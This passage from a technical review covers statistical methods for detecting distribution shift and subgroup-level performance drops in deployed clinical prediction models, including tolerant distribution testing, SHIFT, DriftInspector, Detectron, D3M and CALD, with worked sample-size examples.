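The coincidence count fails if the hospital wants to ignore small changes. Suppose all the categories remain, but 1% of patients move into a single one, perhaps because a clinic starts using a new default code. The ℓ₁ distance is only 0.02, compared with 1 when half the categories vanished. But the average number of coincidences again rises from 8 to 16, so the count cannot distinguish the small change from the large one.

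Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, worked out how much a tolerance must cost when the source shares are known. Let *ε*₁ be the largest distance the user will ignore and *ε*₂ the smallest distance the test must detect. For a test that is right at least 80% of the time in both cases, the required number of cases is roughly

*n* ≈ √*k*/*ε*₂² + (*k*/log *k*) × max{*ε*₁/*ε*₂², (*ε*₁/*ε*₂²)²}

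The formula omits constants and may be too low by a factor of up to log *k*. The first term is the sample size needed to test exact equality, and the second is the addition needed to allow the tolerance. If *ε*₁ is half of *ε*₂, so that the test must separate "close" from "twice as far", the sample size grows with *k*/log *k* instead of √*k*. For *k* = 10,000, *k*/log *k* is 1,086 (using the natural logarithm) and √*k* is 100.

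The next table applies the whole formula to 10,000 categories with *ε*₂ = 0.5, so the test must detect a change affecting a quarter of patients.

| Distance to ignore, *ε*₁ | Patients who may change category | Cost of exact test | Price of tolerance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 400 | 43 | 443 |
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 400 | 217 | 617 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 400 | 434 | 834 |
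| 0.25 | 12.5% | 400 | 1,086 | 1,486 |

With a million categories, the first row would become 4,000 and the last about 76,000. Smaller changes also take more cases to detect. To detect a change affecting 5% of patients among 10,000 categories, the exact test needs about 10,000 cases, and a test that ignores changes half that size needs about 37,000. These figures show how the required number of cases grows, but they are not suitable for planning a study because the missing constants could be large.

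A very small tolerance does not change the order of the sample size. Canonne and colleagues show that the limit for such a tolerance is the smaller of 1/√*k* and *ε*₂/*k*^(1/4). In the example this is 0.01, so the hospital can ignore a change affecting half a percent of its patients with little extra data, but few hospitals would want an alarm for every change larger than that.

Their test compares the number of target cases *X*ᵢ and source cases *Y*ᵢ in each category by adding up

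[(*X*ᵢ − *Y*ᵢ)² − *X*ᵢ − *Y*ᵢ] / *f*ᵢ

If the samples have equal expected size and the category's share has not changed, the numerator averages zero. The analyst estimates the divisor *f*ᵢ from separate cases. It grows with the size of the category and, in large samples, with the size of the category's change. Dividing by it prevents one category, such as the clinic's default code, from dominating the total.

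A better statistic cannot remove the rest of the data requirement. To prove this, Canonne and colleagues constructed two families of distributions, one within the tolerance and one far outside it. When most categories contain only a few cases, samples from the two families look almost the same.

The formula also applies only if the hospital knows the source distribution. If it has only a sample from each side, the sample size required to test exact equality becomes the larger of √*k*/*ε*₂² and *k*^(2/3)/*ε*₂^(4/3). In the example, this is about 1,170 instead of 400. Even with 20,000 source patients, the hospital would have only two per category on average across 10,000 categories, too few to know the source shares precisely.

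### Can another measure of distance make the tolerance free?

The number of cases needed depends on how the hospital measures the changes it wants to ignore. *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright, 2017) compares several measures, including the χ²-divergence, Σ(*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)²/*q*ᵢ. If the source distribution is known, a test can ignore small changes in this measure and still need only on the order of √*k* cases. If the hospital has to sample both distributions, it needs at least on the order of *k*/log *k* cases.

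Allowing a tolerance in the ℓ₂ distance, √Σ(*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)², does not increase the order of the number of samples needed in either situation, but a sensible tolerance is hard to choose. The loss of half the categories and the clinic's new default code both have an ℓ₂ distance of 0.01, although the first affects half of all patients and the second 1%. A tolerance large enough to allow the new code would therefore also allow the loss of 5,000 categories.

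### From categories to subgroups

The same pattern appears when the analyst measures performance changes in many subgroups. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2025) studies *d* unknown quantities, each measured with an independent normal error of the same size. These could be the performance drops in *d* equal groups of patients, each estimated with standard error *s*.

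Suppose there are *d* = 100 groups and the hospital asks about the average absolute change, which counts improvements as well as drops. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a test of "no group has changed" can detect an average change of about *s*/*d*^(1/4), or 0.32*s*. An estimate of the average change has an error of about *s*. Because *s* shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the test needs about a tenth as many patients as the estimate for the same sensitivity.

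This advantage lasts only while the tolerance is small. Tolerating an average change of up to about *s*/√*d*, or 0.1*s*, requires no extra data. Beyond that, the data needed increase with the tolerance, and at a tolerance of about *s* the test needs as many data as estimation. Kania and colleagues conclude that a test based on an estimate is preferable beyond this point.

With 2,500 patients, or 25 in each group, *s* is about 7 points for a model with a 15% error rate, and the free tolerance is about 0.7 points. A tolerance of 5 points is close to the level at which testing has no advantage.

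The free tolerance also depends on the test. Kania and colleagues show that a test that adds up the squared changes, as the classical χ² test does, has a free tolerance of only about *s*/*d*^(3/4) per group, or 0.03*s*. Adding up the absolute changes instead raises it to 0.1*s* without making the test less sensitive. If the hospital measures the overall change by the square root of the sum of squares, testing for no change and estimating the amount of change need sample sizes of the same order, even without a tolerance.

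### Detecting harm without finding all of it

A yes-or-no answer can also need fewer data because it doesn't require identifying every affected group. *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features* (2011) reviews theory on large sets of measurements of which only a few contain a real effect. When those effects are strong enough to detect but too weak to locate reliably, an analyst can tell that some exist but not where most of them are. Whenever the effects are strong enough to detect, the analyst can also estimate the share of measurements affected. A yes-or-no answer therefore needs fewer data than locating the effects, but not necessarily fewer than estimating that share.

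If the model's accuracy has dropped by 5 points in five of the twenty equal groups, a hospital using a Bonferroni correction needs about 230 patients per group for an 80% chance of flagging at least one harmed group. It needs about 720 per group for the same chance of flagging a given harmed group. Flagging at least one takes roughly a third as many patients because there are five chances to find one. If only one group were harmed, both goals would require the same number of patients.

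The omnibus question still needs fewer patients if the hospital wants to ignore drops of up to 3 points. The two figures become about 1,760 and 5,010 patients per group, almost a threefold difference. But both are about seven times as large as before, so the tolerance raises the number of patients needed by far more than the omnibus question lowers it.

### Does the theory apply to a model's risk?

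The √*k* saving does not apply to the overall risk, because risk is a single average no matter how many categories the inputs have. A hospital can estimate its overall risk from a few hundred labelled cases without knowing how common each kind of patient is.

The theory applies to tests for any change in the inputs. If the categories capture everything in the inputs that affects the error rate, a covariate shift cannot change that rate by more than half the ℓ₁ distance between the old and new category distributions. A hospital could therefore rule out a covariate shift that raises the error rate by more than 5 percentage points by showing that the distance is below 0.1. With 10,000 categories, this would take tens of thousands of unlabelled cases if the hospital also wanted the test to tolerate small changes. Showing directly that the error rate had not risen by more than 5 points would take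 about 370 labelled cases, and would cover outcome shifts as well.

The formulas describe the worst case over all possible distributions, and real data are often easier. Canonne and colleagues give a version of their result in which the number of samples needed depends on the source distribution and falls when most cases belong to a few categories. Real shifts can also be large and affect many variables at once. *AEGIS*, a system for monitoring medical AI, compared patients from two hospitals on each of 34 features separately. Its drift score separated batches from the two hospitals with an AUROC of 0.82 with 25 patients per batch, and perfectly with 100.

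In other respects, the worst case is too demanding to be useful. A record with 50 yes-or-no variables has 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, and even the square root of that number is about 34 million. No hospital can test for every possible change in such records, so a practical test has to look for particular kinds of change, such as changes in single variables or in the model's outputs.

The claim by Singh and colleagues that tests need fewer data is therefore strongest for a null hypothesis of no change at all. Their own subgroup tests are usually used for a harder question, whether a shift exceeds a set tolerance in a subgroup of at least a minimum size. The user sets both thresholds in advance, because alarms about negligible shifts would lead people to ignore alarms. With a tolerance of several points, the theory no longer implies that testing needs far fewer data than estimation. Testing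 still needs somewhat fewer because it doesn't have to find every affected patient, but the difference depends on how many groups have been harmed and how badly.

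## Can a test find a harmed subgroup when data are too few to map it?

A test can show that some subgroup has been harmed without identifying exactly who belongs to it, but the published evidence comes mostly from samples of thousands. Mapping the harm means estimating its size in every subgroup, and most subgroups are too small for that. In *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, the median subgroup held 308 patients. Even with 500 patients per group, the chance of detecting a gap of 0.05 on the audit's fairness measure was only 9%. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* reports adequate power for 75% of subgroups defined by one variable, 31% of those defined by two, and none defined by three.

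Singh and colleagues base their claim that tests suit limited data on SHIFT, a framework that avoids mapping the harmed subgroup. Its first stage tests whether any sizeable subgroup has lost too much accuracy. If one has, the second stage tests whether a change in a few variables could explain the loss.

### The first stage: is any subgroup badly affected?

The user chooses a minimum subgroup size, such as 5% of cases in both settings, and a tolerance, *τ*. As before, *Z*₀(*x*) and *Z*₁(*x*) are the model's expected losses on source and target cases with input *x*, and *E*₀ and *E*₁ are averages over source and target inputs. The null hypothesis for outcome shift is that, for every subgroup *A* of at least the minimum size,

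*E*₁[*Z*₁(*X*) − *Z*₀(*X*) | *X* ∈ *A*] ≤ *τ*

In words, changes in outcomes have not raised the model's average loss by more than the tolerance in any such subgroup. The null hypothesis for covariate shift is the same statement about changes in the mix of patients within each subgroup:

*E*₁[*Z*₀(*X*) | *X* ∈ *A*] − *E*₀[*Z*₀(*X*) | *X* ∈ *A*] ≤ *τ*

These are the two parts of the overall drop, applied to one subgroup at a time. The covariate part still requires no target labels.

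Testing the parts separately helps direct a repair, but it can miss a subgroup whose total loss exceeds the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points, a subgroup that lost 4 points to each kind of shift would be 8 points worse off, yet both null hypotheses would be true. The two tests together can also have a false-alarm rate of up to 10%.

### Learning one subgroup, then testing it

There are infinitely many possible subgroups, so SHIFT tests only one that looks promising. For outcome shift, the procedure is:

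1. Split the source and target cases into a learning part and a testing part.
2. On the learning part, fit models of *Z*₀ and *Z*₁. The candidate subgroup contains every case for which the predicted rise, *Ẑ*₁(*x*) − *Ẑ*₀(*x*), exceeds *τ*.
3. On the testing part, estimate the average rise within the candidate subgroup. Correct it for errors in the fitted source model, using reweighted source cases as in the debiased estimate of the overall drop.
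4. Reject the null hypothesis if the estimate exceeds *τ* by more than sampling error would explain. SHIFT judges this by repeatedly giving the cases random weights and recomputing the centred estimate.

The rule in step 2 follows from rewriting the null hypothesis to say that the total excess, *E*₁[(*Z*₁ − *Z*₀ − *τ*) × 1{*X* ∈ *A*}], is at most zero for every subgroup *A*. Adding a patient whose expected rise is above *τ* increases the total, and adding one whose expected rise is below *τ* reduces it, so the best candidate contains everyone above *τ* and no one else. Covariate shift has no such simple rule because adding a patient changes the subgroup's composition in both settings. SHIFT therefore searches a grid of possible subgroups.

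Suppose the second hospital now has 400 patients with known outcomes and uses half of them for learning. The fitted models point to older patients with kidney disease, who make up a fifth of the total, so 40 of them are in the testing half. The source error rate for such patients is 25%, which we treat as exact, and the tolerance is 5 points. The hospital needs at least 18 errors among the 40 to reject, because a true rate of 30% produces that many in only about 3% of samples. If their true rate has risen to 50%, the test has 79% power. The overall error rate would have risen by only 5 points, which is within the tolerance, so a test of the overall drop should not raise an alarm.

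Splitting the data protects against false alarms because a subgroup that looks bad by chance in the learning half has no tendency to look bad again in the testing half. If the hospital instead picked the worst of twenty unaffected, independent groups and tested it on the same patients it had used to pick it, it would find a p-value below 5% in 64% of samples.

### What one candidate saves and what it can miss

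Testing one candidate avoids the correction for multiple tests. Combining up to three of 20 yes-or-no variables gives 9,920 subgroups. A Bonferroni correction for that many tests raises the rejection threshold from 1.6 standard errors to 4.4, so the hospital would need about four and a half times as many patients in a given subgroup for 80% power. Splitting the data in half only doubles the number of patients needed. This comparison somewhat overstates how many fewer patients splitting requires, because overlapping subgroups need a weaker correction and the learning half may not find the right candidate.

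The test can lose most of its power if the candidate subgroup is poorly chosen. Suppose only 20 of the 40 patients in the candidate subgroup are affected and the rest still have an error rate of 25%. The power then falls from 79% to about 20%, although the affected patients are harmed just as much. A poor choice is more likely when the sample is small, because only half of the data can be used to find who is affected, and the other half is needed to confirm it.

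Splitting the data also discards information. *Selective randomization inference for subgroup effects with continuous biomarkers* (2025) studied a similar problem in clinical trials, where researchers first look for patients who benefit from a treatment and then test the benefit. In its simulations, a method that used all the data had more power than splitting, and nearly as much as a test run on the true subgroup. That method relies on random assignment of treatments, which has no counterpart when a model moves between hospitals. SHIFT can recover some of the lost information by swapping the roles of the two parts and combining the results.

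Like the alarm test for the overall risk, the fourth step gives a confidence bound. If the model made 22 errors on the 40 patients, the one-sided 95% lower bound on their error rate would be about 41%, and the hospital could report a rise of at least 16 points. This is also a lower bound on the rise in the worst-affected subgroup of that size, because that rise is at least as large as the rise in this subgroup. The procedure may have missed a worse subgroup, so it does not give an upper bound. The reduction in the data needed therefore comes from concentrating on one subgroup, and an analyst who does that can report an estimate as easily as a yes-or-no answer.

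*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-Case Subpopulations* describes a method that estimates a model's performance in the worst subpopulation of a chosen size, again in two stages. The method estimates performance in one population, so an analyst would have to extend it to measure a drop between two populations.

### An irrelevant variable can set off the covariate test

As defined above, the covariate test can flag changes that are unrelated to the model's errors. Suppose weekend admissions rise from 10% to 50% of patients in both age groups, while the age mix stays as it was in the source and the model still errs on 10% of younger patients and 25% of older ones. The overall risk stays at 15%. But the error rate in the odd subgroup "under 65 or admitted at the weekend" rises from 10.7% to 13%, because older patients now make up a larger share of it.

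With a tolerance of 2 points, the null hypothesis is false even though no patient has become harder to predict. Singh and colleagues therefore use the learning part to remove variables uncorrelated with the loss before running the covariate tests. This left 18 of 34 variables in one case study and 20 of 27 in the other.

### Detecting a small subgroup in simulations

In the most relevant simulation, each case had ten variables, and the data changed only in a subgroup where the first variable was extreme, about 8% of cases. In the outcome-shift version, overall accuracy fell by only half a percentage point, which implies a drop of roughly 6 points inside the subgroup. The team compared SHIFT with MMD and with KCI, a kernel test of conditional independence. The table shows how often each test detected the shift, with the reported intervals.

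| Shift within the subgroup | SHIFT | KCI | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome shift | 0.56 (0.42 to 0.70) | 0.26 (0.16 to 0.40) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.16) |
| Covariate shift | 0.94 (0.84 to 0.98) | 0 (0 to 0) | 0.46 (0.32 to 0.60) |

SHIFT did clearly better in both cases, though it still missed the outcome shift nearly half the time. The intervals are wide because the simulation was repeated only a few times. The paper reports 25 repetitions, but a rate of 0.26 is impossible with 25, whereas all the reported rates are possible with 50.

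The paper also gives two sample sizes. In the main text, each setting has 8,000 cases, split into halves. According to the appendix, the team cut this to 2,000 for this comparison because the kernel tests were slow, and gave SHIFT 20% of the cases for learning and 80% for testing. On the appendix's figures, about 31 affected target cases were available for learning the subgroup and about 125 for the test.

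The tolerance was zero in this comparison because the kernel tests cannot be set to ignore small changes. The results therefore apply to the easier question of whether any subgroup has become worse at all, and provide little evidence about power when the user wants to ignore drops of several points.

The results also show that harm is easier to detect than to locate. Singh and colleagues report that SHIFT recovered the true subgroup with 74% accuracy for the outcome shift but only 42% for the covariate shift, even though it detected the covariate shift far more often. If accuracy here means the share of cases placed correctly, a rule that put nobody in the subgroup would have scored about 92%.

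### Are 500 cases enough?

Singh and colleagues report that SHIFT can detect changes with as few as 500 cases. Those detections come from two other simulations, in which the shift also lowered overall accuracy, from 83.8% to 77.9% in one and from 90.9% to 85.5% in the other. With 500 cases from each setting, an ordinary one-sided comparison of overall error rates would detect the drop about 77% of the time in the first simulation and 84% in the second. The 500-case results therefore do not show that SHIFT can find harm that is hidden in the average.

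Their own advice is more cautious. They recommend a minimum subgroup size of at least 100 cases "to have decent power", whereas 5% of 500 cases is only 25. A 5% subgroup would need 2,000 cases in total to reach 100 members, and an even split would leave only 50 of them for the test. Even if all 100 were available for testing, the power to detect a 5-point drop would be only about 40%, as for the second hospital's first 100 patients. Under this advice, the smallest subgroup that hospital could test would be all 100 patients.

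The false-alarm rate is also less certain in small samples. SHIFT's guarantee on that rate holds as the samples grow, provided the fitted models of losses and weights improve fast enough. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* uses a different statistic, and in its simulations the actual error rates for small subgroups were far from nominal and came closer only from about 200 cases. The 40-patient example above avoided this problem by using an exact test and treating the source error rate as known, but SHIFT has to estimate that rate.

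### What SHIFT found in real data

Both of the main case studies had thousands of cases:

| | Health insurance | Hospital readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Nebraska, 3,166 people | Academic hospital, 7,468 patients |
| Target | Louisiana, 12,000 people | Safety-net hospital, 6,515 patients |
| Tolerance | 5 points | 2 points |
| Overall drop in accuracy | 13.7 points | 6.1 points |
| First-stage flags | Outcome and covariate shift | Outcome and covariate shift |
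| One subgroup found | 50.6% of target, from the outcome test | 41.8% of target, from the covariate test |
| Drop in that subgroup | 19.4 points | 15.4 points |

In the insurance data, the affected people tended to be unemployed or to have parents outside the labour force. At the safety-net hospital, the affected people were heart failure patients with many emergency visits. Singh and colleagues consider both findings plausible. Insurance in the United States depends heavily on employment, and patients at a safety-net hospital use the emergency department for different reasons than patients at an academic hospital.

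These subgroups were large enough to map. Half of the safety-net patients were available for testing, so the subgroup had about 1,360 patients, enough to estimate its error rate to within 2.7 points. The corresponding subgroup in Louisiana had about 3,000 people. The overall drop in accuracy also exceeded the tolerance in both studies, so an ordinary accuracy check would have detected it. SHIFT contributed by showing that the drop was concentrated in subgroups and by separating the two kinds of shift.

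In a third example, closer to the case SHIFT was designed for, a classifier of toxic online comments was only 1.3 points less accurate on comments that mentioned women than on the rest. SHIFT found evidence that covariate shift had lowered accuracy by more than 5 points in some subgroup containing at least 5% of comments. It found no evidence that outcome shift had done so (p = 0.83). Comments in the flagged subgroup discussed politics, society, race and identity more often when they mentioned women. This is evidence that the method can find harm behind a small average change, but the data set is a large public benchmark, so the example does not show whether the method works with few cases.

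### The second stage flags what it cannot rule out

Once the first stage has rejected a null hypothesis, SHIFT looks for variables that could explain the drop. It builds partial shifts in a few chosen variables, much as Feng and colleagues did in their decomposition. Let *Z*ₛ(*x*) be the expected loss under a partial outcome shift. The second-stage null hypothesis is that, for every subgroup *A* of at least the minimum size,

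*E*₁[*Z*₁(*X*) − *Z*ₛ(*X*) | *X* ∈ *A*] ≤ *τ*

If this is true, the chosen variables explain the harm in every subgroup to within the tolerance. The covariate version compares the actual covariate shift with a partial one in the same way. SHIFT tests each explanation with the same split, each time learning a new subgroup where that explanation leaves the most harm unexplained.

In its first stage, SHIFT flags a shift when it rejects the null hypothesis, but in its second stage it flags a set of variables when it does *not* reject the null, because the data have not ruled out those variables as an explanation.

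As a result, the test flags more variables when data are limited. Suppose the error rate of older patients with kidney disease has risen by 25 points. A shift in kidney disease predicts a 22-point rise, leaving 3 points unexplained, which is within the tolerance of 5. A shift in weekend admissions predicts only a 2-point rise, leaving 23 unexplained. Using the normal approximation and treating the predicted rates as exact, a test on 40 such patients would fail to rule out weekend admissions 26% of the time, and a test on 10 would fail 69% of the time. With 10 patients and 20 equally irrelevant variables, the hospital could expect about 14 false leads.

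Without bias correction, Singh and colleagues' method flagged an outcome shift that did not exist in one of their simulations. The correction kept false alarms to the intended rate, but they acknowledge that it also reduced the method's power to rule out wrong explanations, so it was likely to flag more of them than necessary. They argue that this caution may be desirable "if we do not want to miss potential ways to fix the performance shift".

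If the true explanation is among the candidates, a 5% test wrongly removes it at most 5% of the time in large samples. The flagged variables therefore resemble a confidence interval, which also consists of the values that a test did not reject. A long list, like a wide interval, means that the data are not very informative. The 5% guarantee is better than that of the earlier intervals for variable importance, which fail for variables with no effect. But if the true explanation is not among the candidates, the guarantee does not apply, and SHIFT may reject every candidate or, with too few data, fail to reject some wrong ones.

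SHIFT's diagrams can make a weak result look strong. They show each explanation's p-value as the strength of its flag, but a high p-value may only mean that few cases were available to test the explanation. A hospital that ranked explanations by p-value could put an untested one above a good one.

In each of two simulations, with 8,000 cases per setting, two variables had shifted but only one had a large enough effect to matter. SHIFT's second stage flagged only that one, while Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on single variables flagged both in the covariate simulation.

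The case studies had too many variables to try every combination (34 variables have about 17 billion subsets), so the team grouped them into a few broad categories. In the insurance data, demographic variables could explain both kinds of shift. In the readmission data, the leading candidate for both was the number of emergency visits. The team checked this variable and found that the two hospitals had extracted it differently.

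### Monitoring every subgroup instead

SHIFT learns a single subgroup because testing all of them is demanding. Drift detectors for data streams usually track only the overall error rate. In *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) tested four such detectors on simulated loan decisions, changing the correct answers for one random subgroup at a time. All four were nearly perfect when the subgroup made up about 10% of the data or more, but none was satisfactory for smaller subgroups, even with 200,000 labelled cases per run. In one example, the model's accuracy fell to zero for 2% of the population while overall accuracy fell by about 2 points.

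Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, respond with DriftInspector, which monitors every subgroup that can be described by a combination of recorded attributes and makes up at least 1% of the training data. In a set of US census records, that meant 192,099 overlapping subgroups. For each one, DriftInspector compares accuracy in a reference window, *R*, with accuracy in the current window, *C*:

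*t* = |*μ*_R − *μ*_C| / √(*ν*_R + *ν*_C)

Here *μ* is the estimated accuracy, slightly adjusted for small samples, and *ν* is its variance. DriftInspector raises an alarm if *t* exceeds 5 in any subgroup. The team chose this threshold because it worked well in experiments, but it is close to the 5.15 required by a Bonferroni correction for 192,099 tests.

The high threshold makes harm to small subgroups hard to detect. Each window of census data held about 4,070 labelled records, so a subgroup of 1% had about 41. If the model was right for 37 of the 41 in the reference window, the alarm would go off only if it was right for 17 or fewer in the current window.

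To test the method, the team flipped labels in random subgroups of the census data and blurred photographs in random subgroups of a celebrity-face dataset. The table compares the method with three detectors that track overall accuracy. The results are averaged over subgroups of different sizes.

| Method | Census: drifts missed | Census: false alarms | Faces: drifts missed | Faces: false alarms |
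|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriftInspector | 15% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| DDM | 25% | 2% | 12% | 7% |
| ADWIN | 45% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Page-Hinkley | 26% | 2% | 2% | 57% |

DriftInspector missed fewer drifts than the best alternatives and raised no more false alarms. It was less reliable on one of four simulated streams in which the change affected everyone, raising false alarms in 45% of runs. The artificial changes in the main experiments were often severe. In one example with the photographs, accuracy in the altered subgroup fell by 62 points, far more than in SHIFT's case studies.

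DriftInspector's subgroups come with readable descriptions, such as women under 36 who work in the private sector, whereas an analyst has to summarize SHIFT's learned subgroup with approximate rules. But DriftInspector does not separate covariate shift from outcome shift or let the user set a tolerance, and it needs a high threshold because it runs many tests. When labelled cases are few, SHIFT makes better use of them by testing a single candidate subgroup, provided it can find a good one in the half of the data used for learning.

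Even when a test clearly detects drift, it may not identify the affected group exactly. In the photograph example, the subgroup the team had altered ranked only 17th by *t*, and many of those above it were smaller groups within it. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) found the same difficulty in a much simpler problem, where two of five categories had changed. With 500 cases from each period, the test decisively rejected the hypothesis of no drift, but the method identified exactly the right two categories only 61% of the time, rising to 83% with 1,000 cases and 98% with 5,000.

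Many methods for finding the affected cases run a separate test in each small region of the data. *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (2026) notes that such local tests tend to fail when each case has many variables, as images do, and proposes using a model's predictions instead.

Gradual harm to a small group is even harder to detect. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) calls this an open challenge when data are limited. One direction it suggests, for a hospital that can obtain only a few patients' outcomes, is to choose the patients most likely to reveal a difference.

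## What can be concluded without labels from the new setting?

Unlabelled data can show that a hospital's patients have changed, but not whether outcomes have changed for similar patients. For example, the home-visit programme raises the error rate from 15% to 22% without altering the mix of patients or the model's predictions, so no method that uses only the patient mix and predictions can detect the increase. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) make the same argument in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*. If the inputs have not changed, unlabelled data give no reason to report a drop in accuracy, even though the outcomes could have changed in any way.

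Adding unlabelled patients does not help, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the distribution of inputs but cannot show which outcomes go with them. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a similar limit for models that return a set of possible labels. Every label-free method therefore has to assume that some part of the old relationship between inputs and outcomes still holds.

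### One set of inputs, two error rates

The choice of assumption matters even when the inputs visibly change. Suppose the readmission model predicts a return for 25% of source patients. Of those, 70% return, and 10% of the rest also return, so the error rate is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 10% = 15%. At a new hospital, the model predicts a return for 46% of patients.

Under covariate shift, the hospital might assume that patients with a given prediction return as often as before. The error rate is then 0.46 × 30% + 0.54 × 10% = 19.2%.

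Under label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but patients with a given outcome look the same as before. In the source data, the model predicts a return for 70% of the patients who do return and for 10% of those who don't. If it predicts a return for 46% of the new patients, then 60% of them must return, since 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10% = 46%. The error rate is then 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%.

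With a tolerance of 5 points, the limit is 20%, so the model passes under one assumption and fails under the other. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows more generally that a method that estimates the error correctly under covariate shift will be wrong under label shift, and vice versa. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) does the second calculation separately for each demographic group. This allows the outcome to become more common in one group and rarer in another, but the model's error rates for each outcome must stay fixed within each group.

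### Training models to disagree

Tests for any change in the inputs avoid these assumptions because they do not measure harm. Some newer tests are designed to flag only changes that are likely to make the model perform badly.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, introduced a test called Detectron. It trains new classifiers to match the labels of the source cases and to contradict the deployed model on the target cases. If the source data settle how to classify the target cases, a new classifier can't contradict the model without also getting source cases wrong. If the source data leave the answer open, it can. The procedure is:

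1. Train up to five classifiers in turn, each aiming to contradict the model on the target cases that the earlier ones did not. With *n* target cases, each contradiction has a weight of 1/(*n* + 1), so even *n* contradictions count for less than one correct source case.
2. Record the share of target cases on which at least one classifier contradicts the model.
3. Do the same for 100 equally large samples of unseen source cases. Flag a shift if the target share is higher than 95% of the source shares.

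A second version uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare how uncertain the classifiers' predictions are for each case. The table shows how often this version detected three real shifts: a newer collection of photographs made to resemble an older one, tissue slides from a different hospital, and heart disease records from other health systems. The table also includes D3M, a later method.

| Test | Photographs: 10, 20, 50 cases | Tissue slides: 10, 20, 50 cases | Heart disease: 10, 20, 50 cases |
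|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output probabilities, Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests | 7%, 5%, 12% | 16%, 38%, 87% | 13%, 22%, 46% |
| Detectron | 35%, 56%, 92% | 97%, 100%, 100% | 45%, 88%, 100% |
| D3M | 40%, 45%, 74% | 89%, 93%, 99% | 38%, 25%, 69% |

These results were striking for so few cases, but they show less about harm than the test's name suggests. Ginsberg and colleagues call a shift "harmful" if the target cases lie outside the region where the model can be expected to generalize, even if no one has measured a drop in accuracy. The model may still be right about those cases. All three shifts in the experiment lowered accuracy, so it could not show whether Detectron ignores harmless shifts. The test also assumes that how the outcome depends on the input has not changed.

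Detectron needs the training data and new training runs at every check. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, which needs neither. Developers train the model with a probability distribution over its last layer, so they can sample many slightly different versions of its predictions. They record the largest disagreement between these versions and the model's usual predictions, first on many samples of source cases and then on the target cases. D3M flags the target cases if their disagreement is unusually high compared with the source samples.

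The table's comparison favours D3M because its false-alarm rate was up to 10%, while the other two tests had 5%. D3M's results also varied widely between runs. With 20 heart disease records, its detection rate averaged 25%, lower than with 10 records, and had a standard deviation of 28 points.

The D3M team tested a harmless change and a harmful one. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. Its performance hardly changed over the following years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to older ones, performance fell, and D3M and the rival methods all flagged the change. But D3M's guarantees against missed performance drops and false alarms rest on assumptions about the shift and about how outcomes relate to inputs, which a user without labels cannot check.

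### Can disagreement separate harm from novelty?

The broadest test of this idea comes from work on tabular foundation models, which are trained once on millions of synthetic datasets. Given a labelled table and new rows, these models make predictions for the new rows without further training. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector called CALD for two such models, TabPFN and TabICL.

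CALD takes 128 unlabelled target cases and a set of labelled source cases, the anchor. It briefly retrains the last part of the network to answer correctly on the anchor and to contradict its earlier predictions on the target cases. If the target cases resemble the source, these two goals conflict and the loss on the anchor stays high. If they are very different, the goals hardly interfere and the loss falls. CALD flags a shift when the anchor loss is unusually *low* compared with 50 trial runs on source cases.

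If nothing has changed and the settings were fixed in advance, the false-alarm rate is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%. This guarantee does not cover the published detection rates, because the team chose one setting, the learning rate, using data they knew had shifted. A fixed learning rate gave similar results on average.

They ran CALD on seven shifts that lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points and seven that did not. The table averages their results over each set of seven.

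| Signal | Harmful shifts flagged | Harmless shifts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| Model's highest predicted probability | 95% | 55% |
| A version of MMD | 94% | 83% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how unusual a case is | 65% | 39% |

CALD with TabICL had a high detection rate and raised fewer unnecessary flags than MMD, but it still flagged more than 40% of the harmless shifts. It did modestly better than tracking the model's highest predicted probability. On a bank's marketing data and on readmission records of patients with diabetes, CALD flagged harmless shifts at least 92% of the time with either model.

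The team explains why such flags are hard to avoid. Under covariate shift, accuracy falls only if cases the model gets wrong become more common. CALD responds to any large enough change in the mix of inputs, including changes among cases the model gets right. They prove that no detector of this kind can track harm perfectly. They also state that CALD's scope excludes label shift, changes in how outcomes depend on inputs, and engineering errors.

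### Testing the model's estimated accuracy

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) tests whether accuracy has fallen by more than a set tolerance, which is closer to what a hospital wants to know. It first trains a logistic regression on labelled source cases to estimate the probability that each prediction is correct, using signals from the model's output such as its highest predicted probability and the gap between its top two choices. It then averages these estimates over the target cases and over a separate set of source cases, and uses a non-inferiority test to compare the two averages. The filter returns "suitable" if the test shows that estimated accuracy has not fallen by more than the tolerance, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

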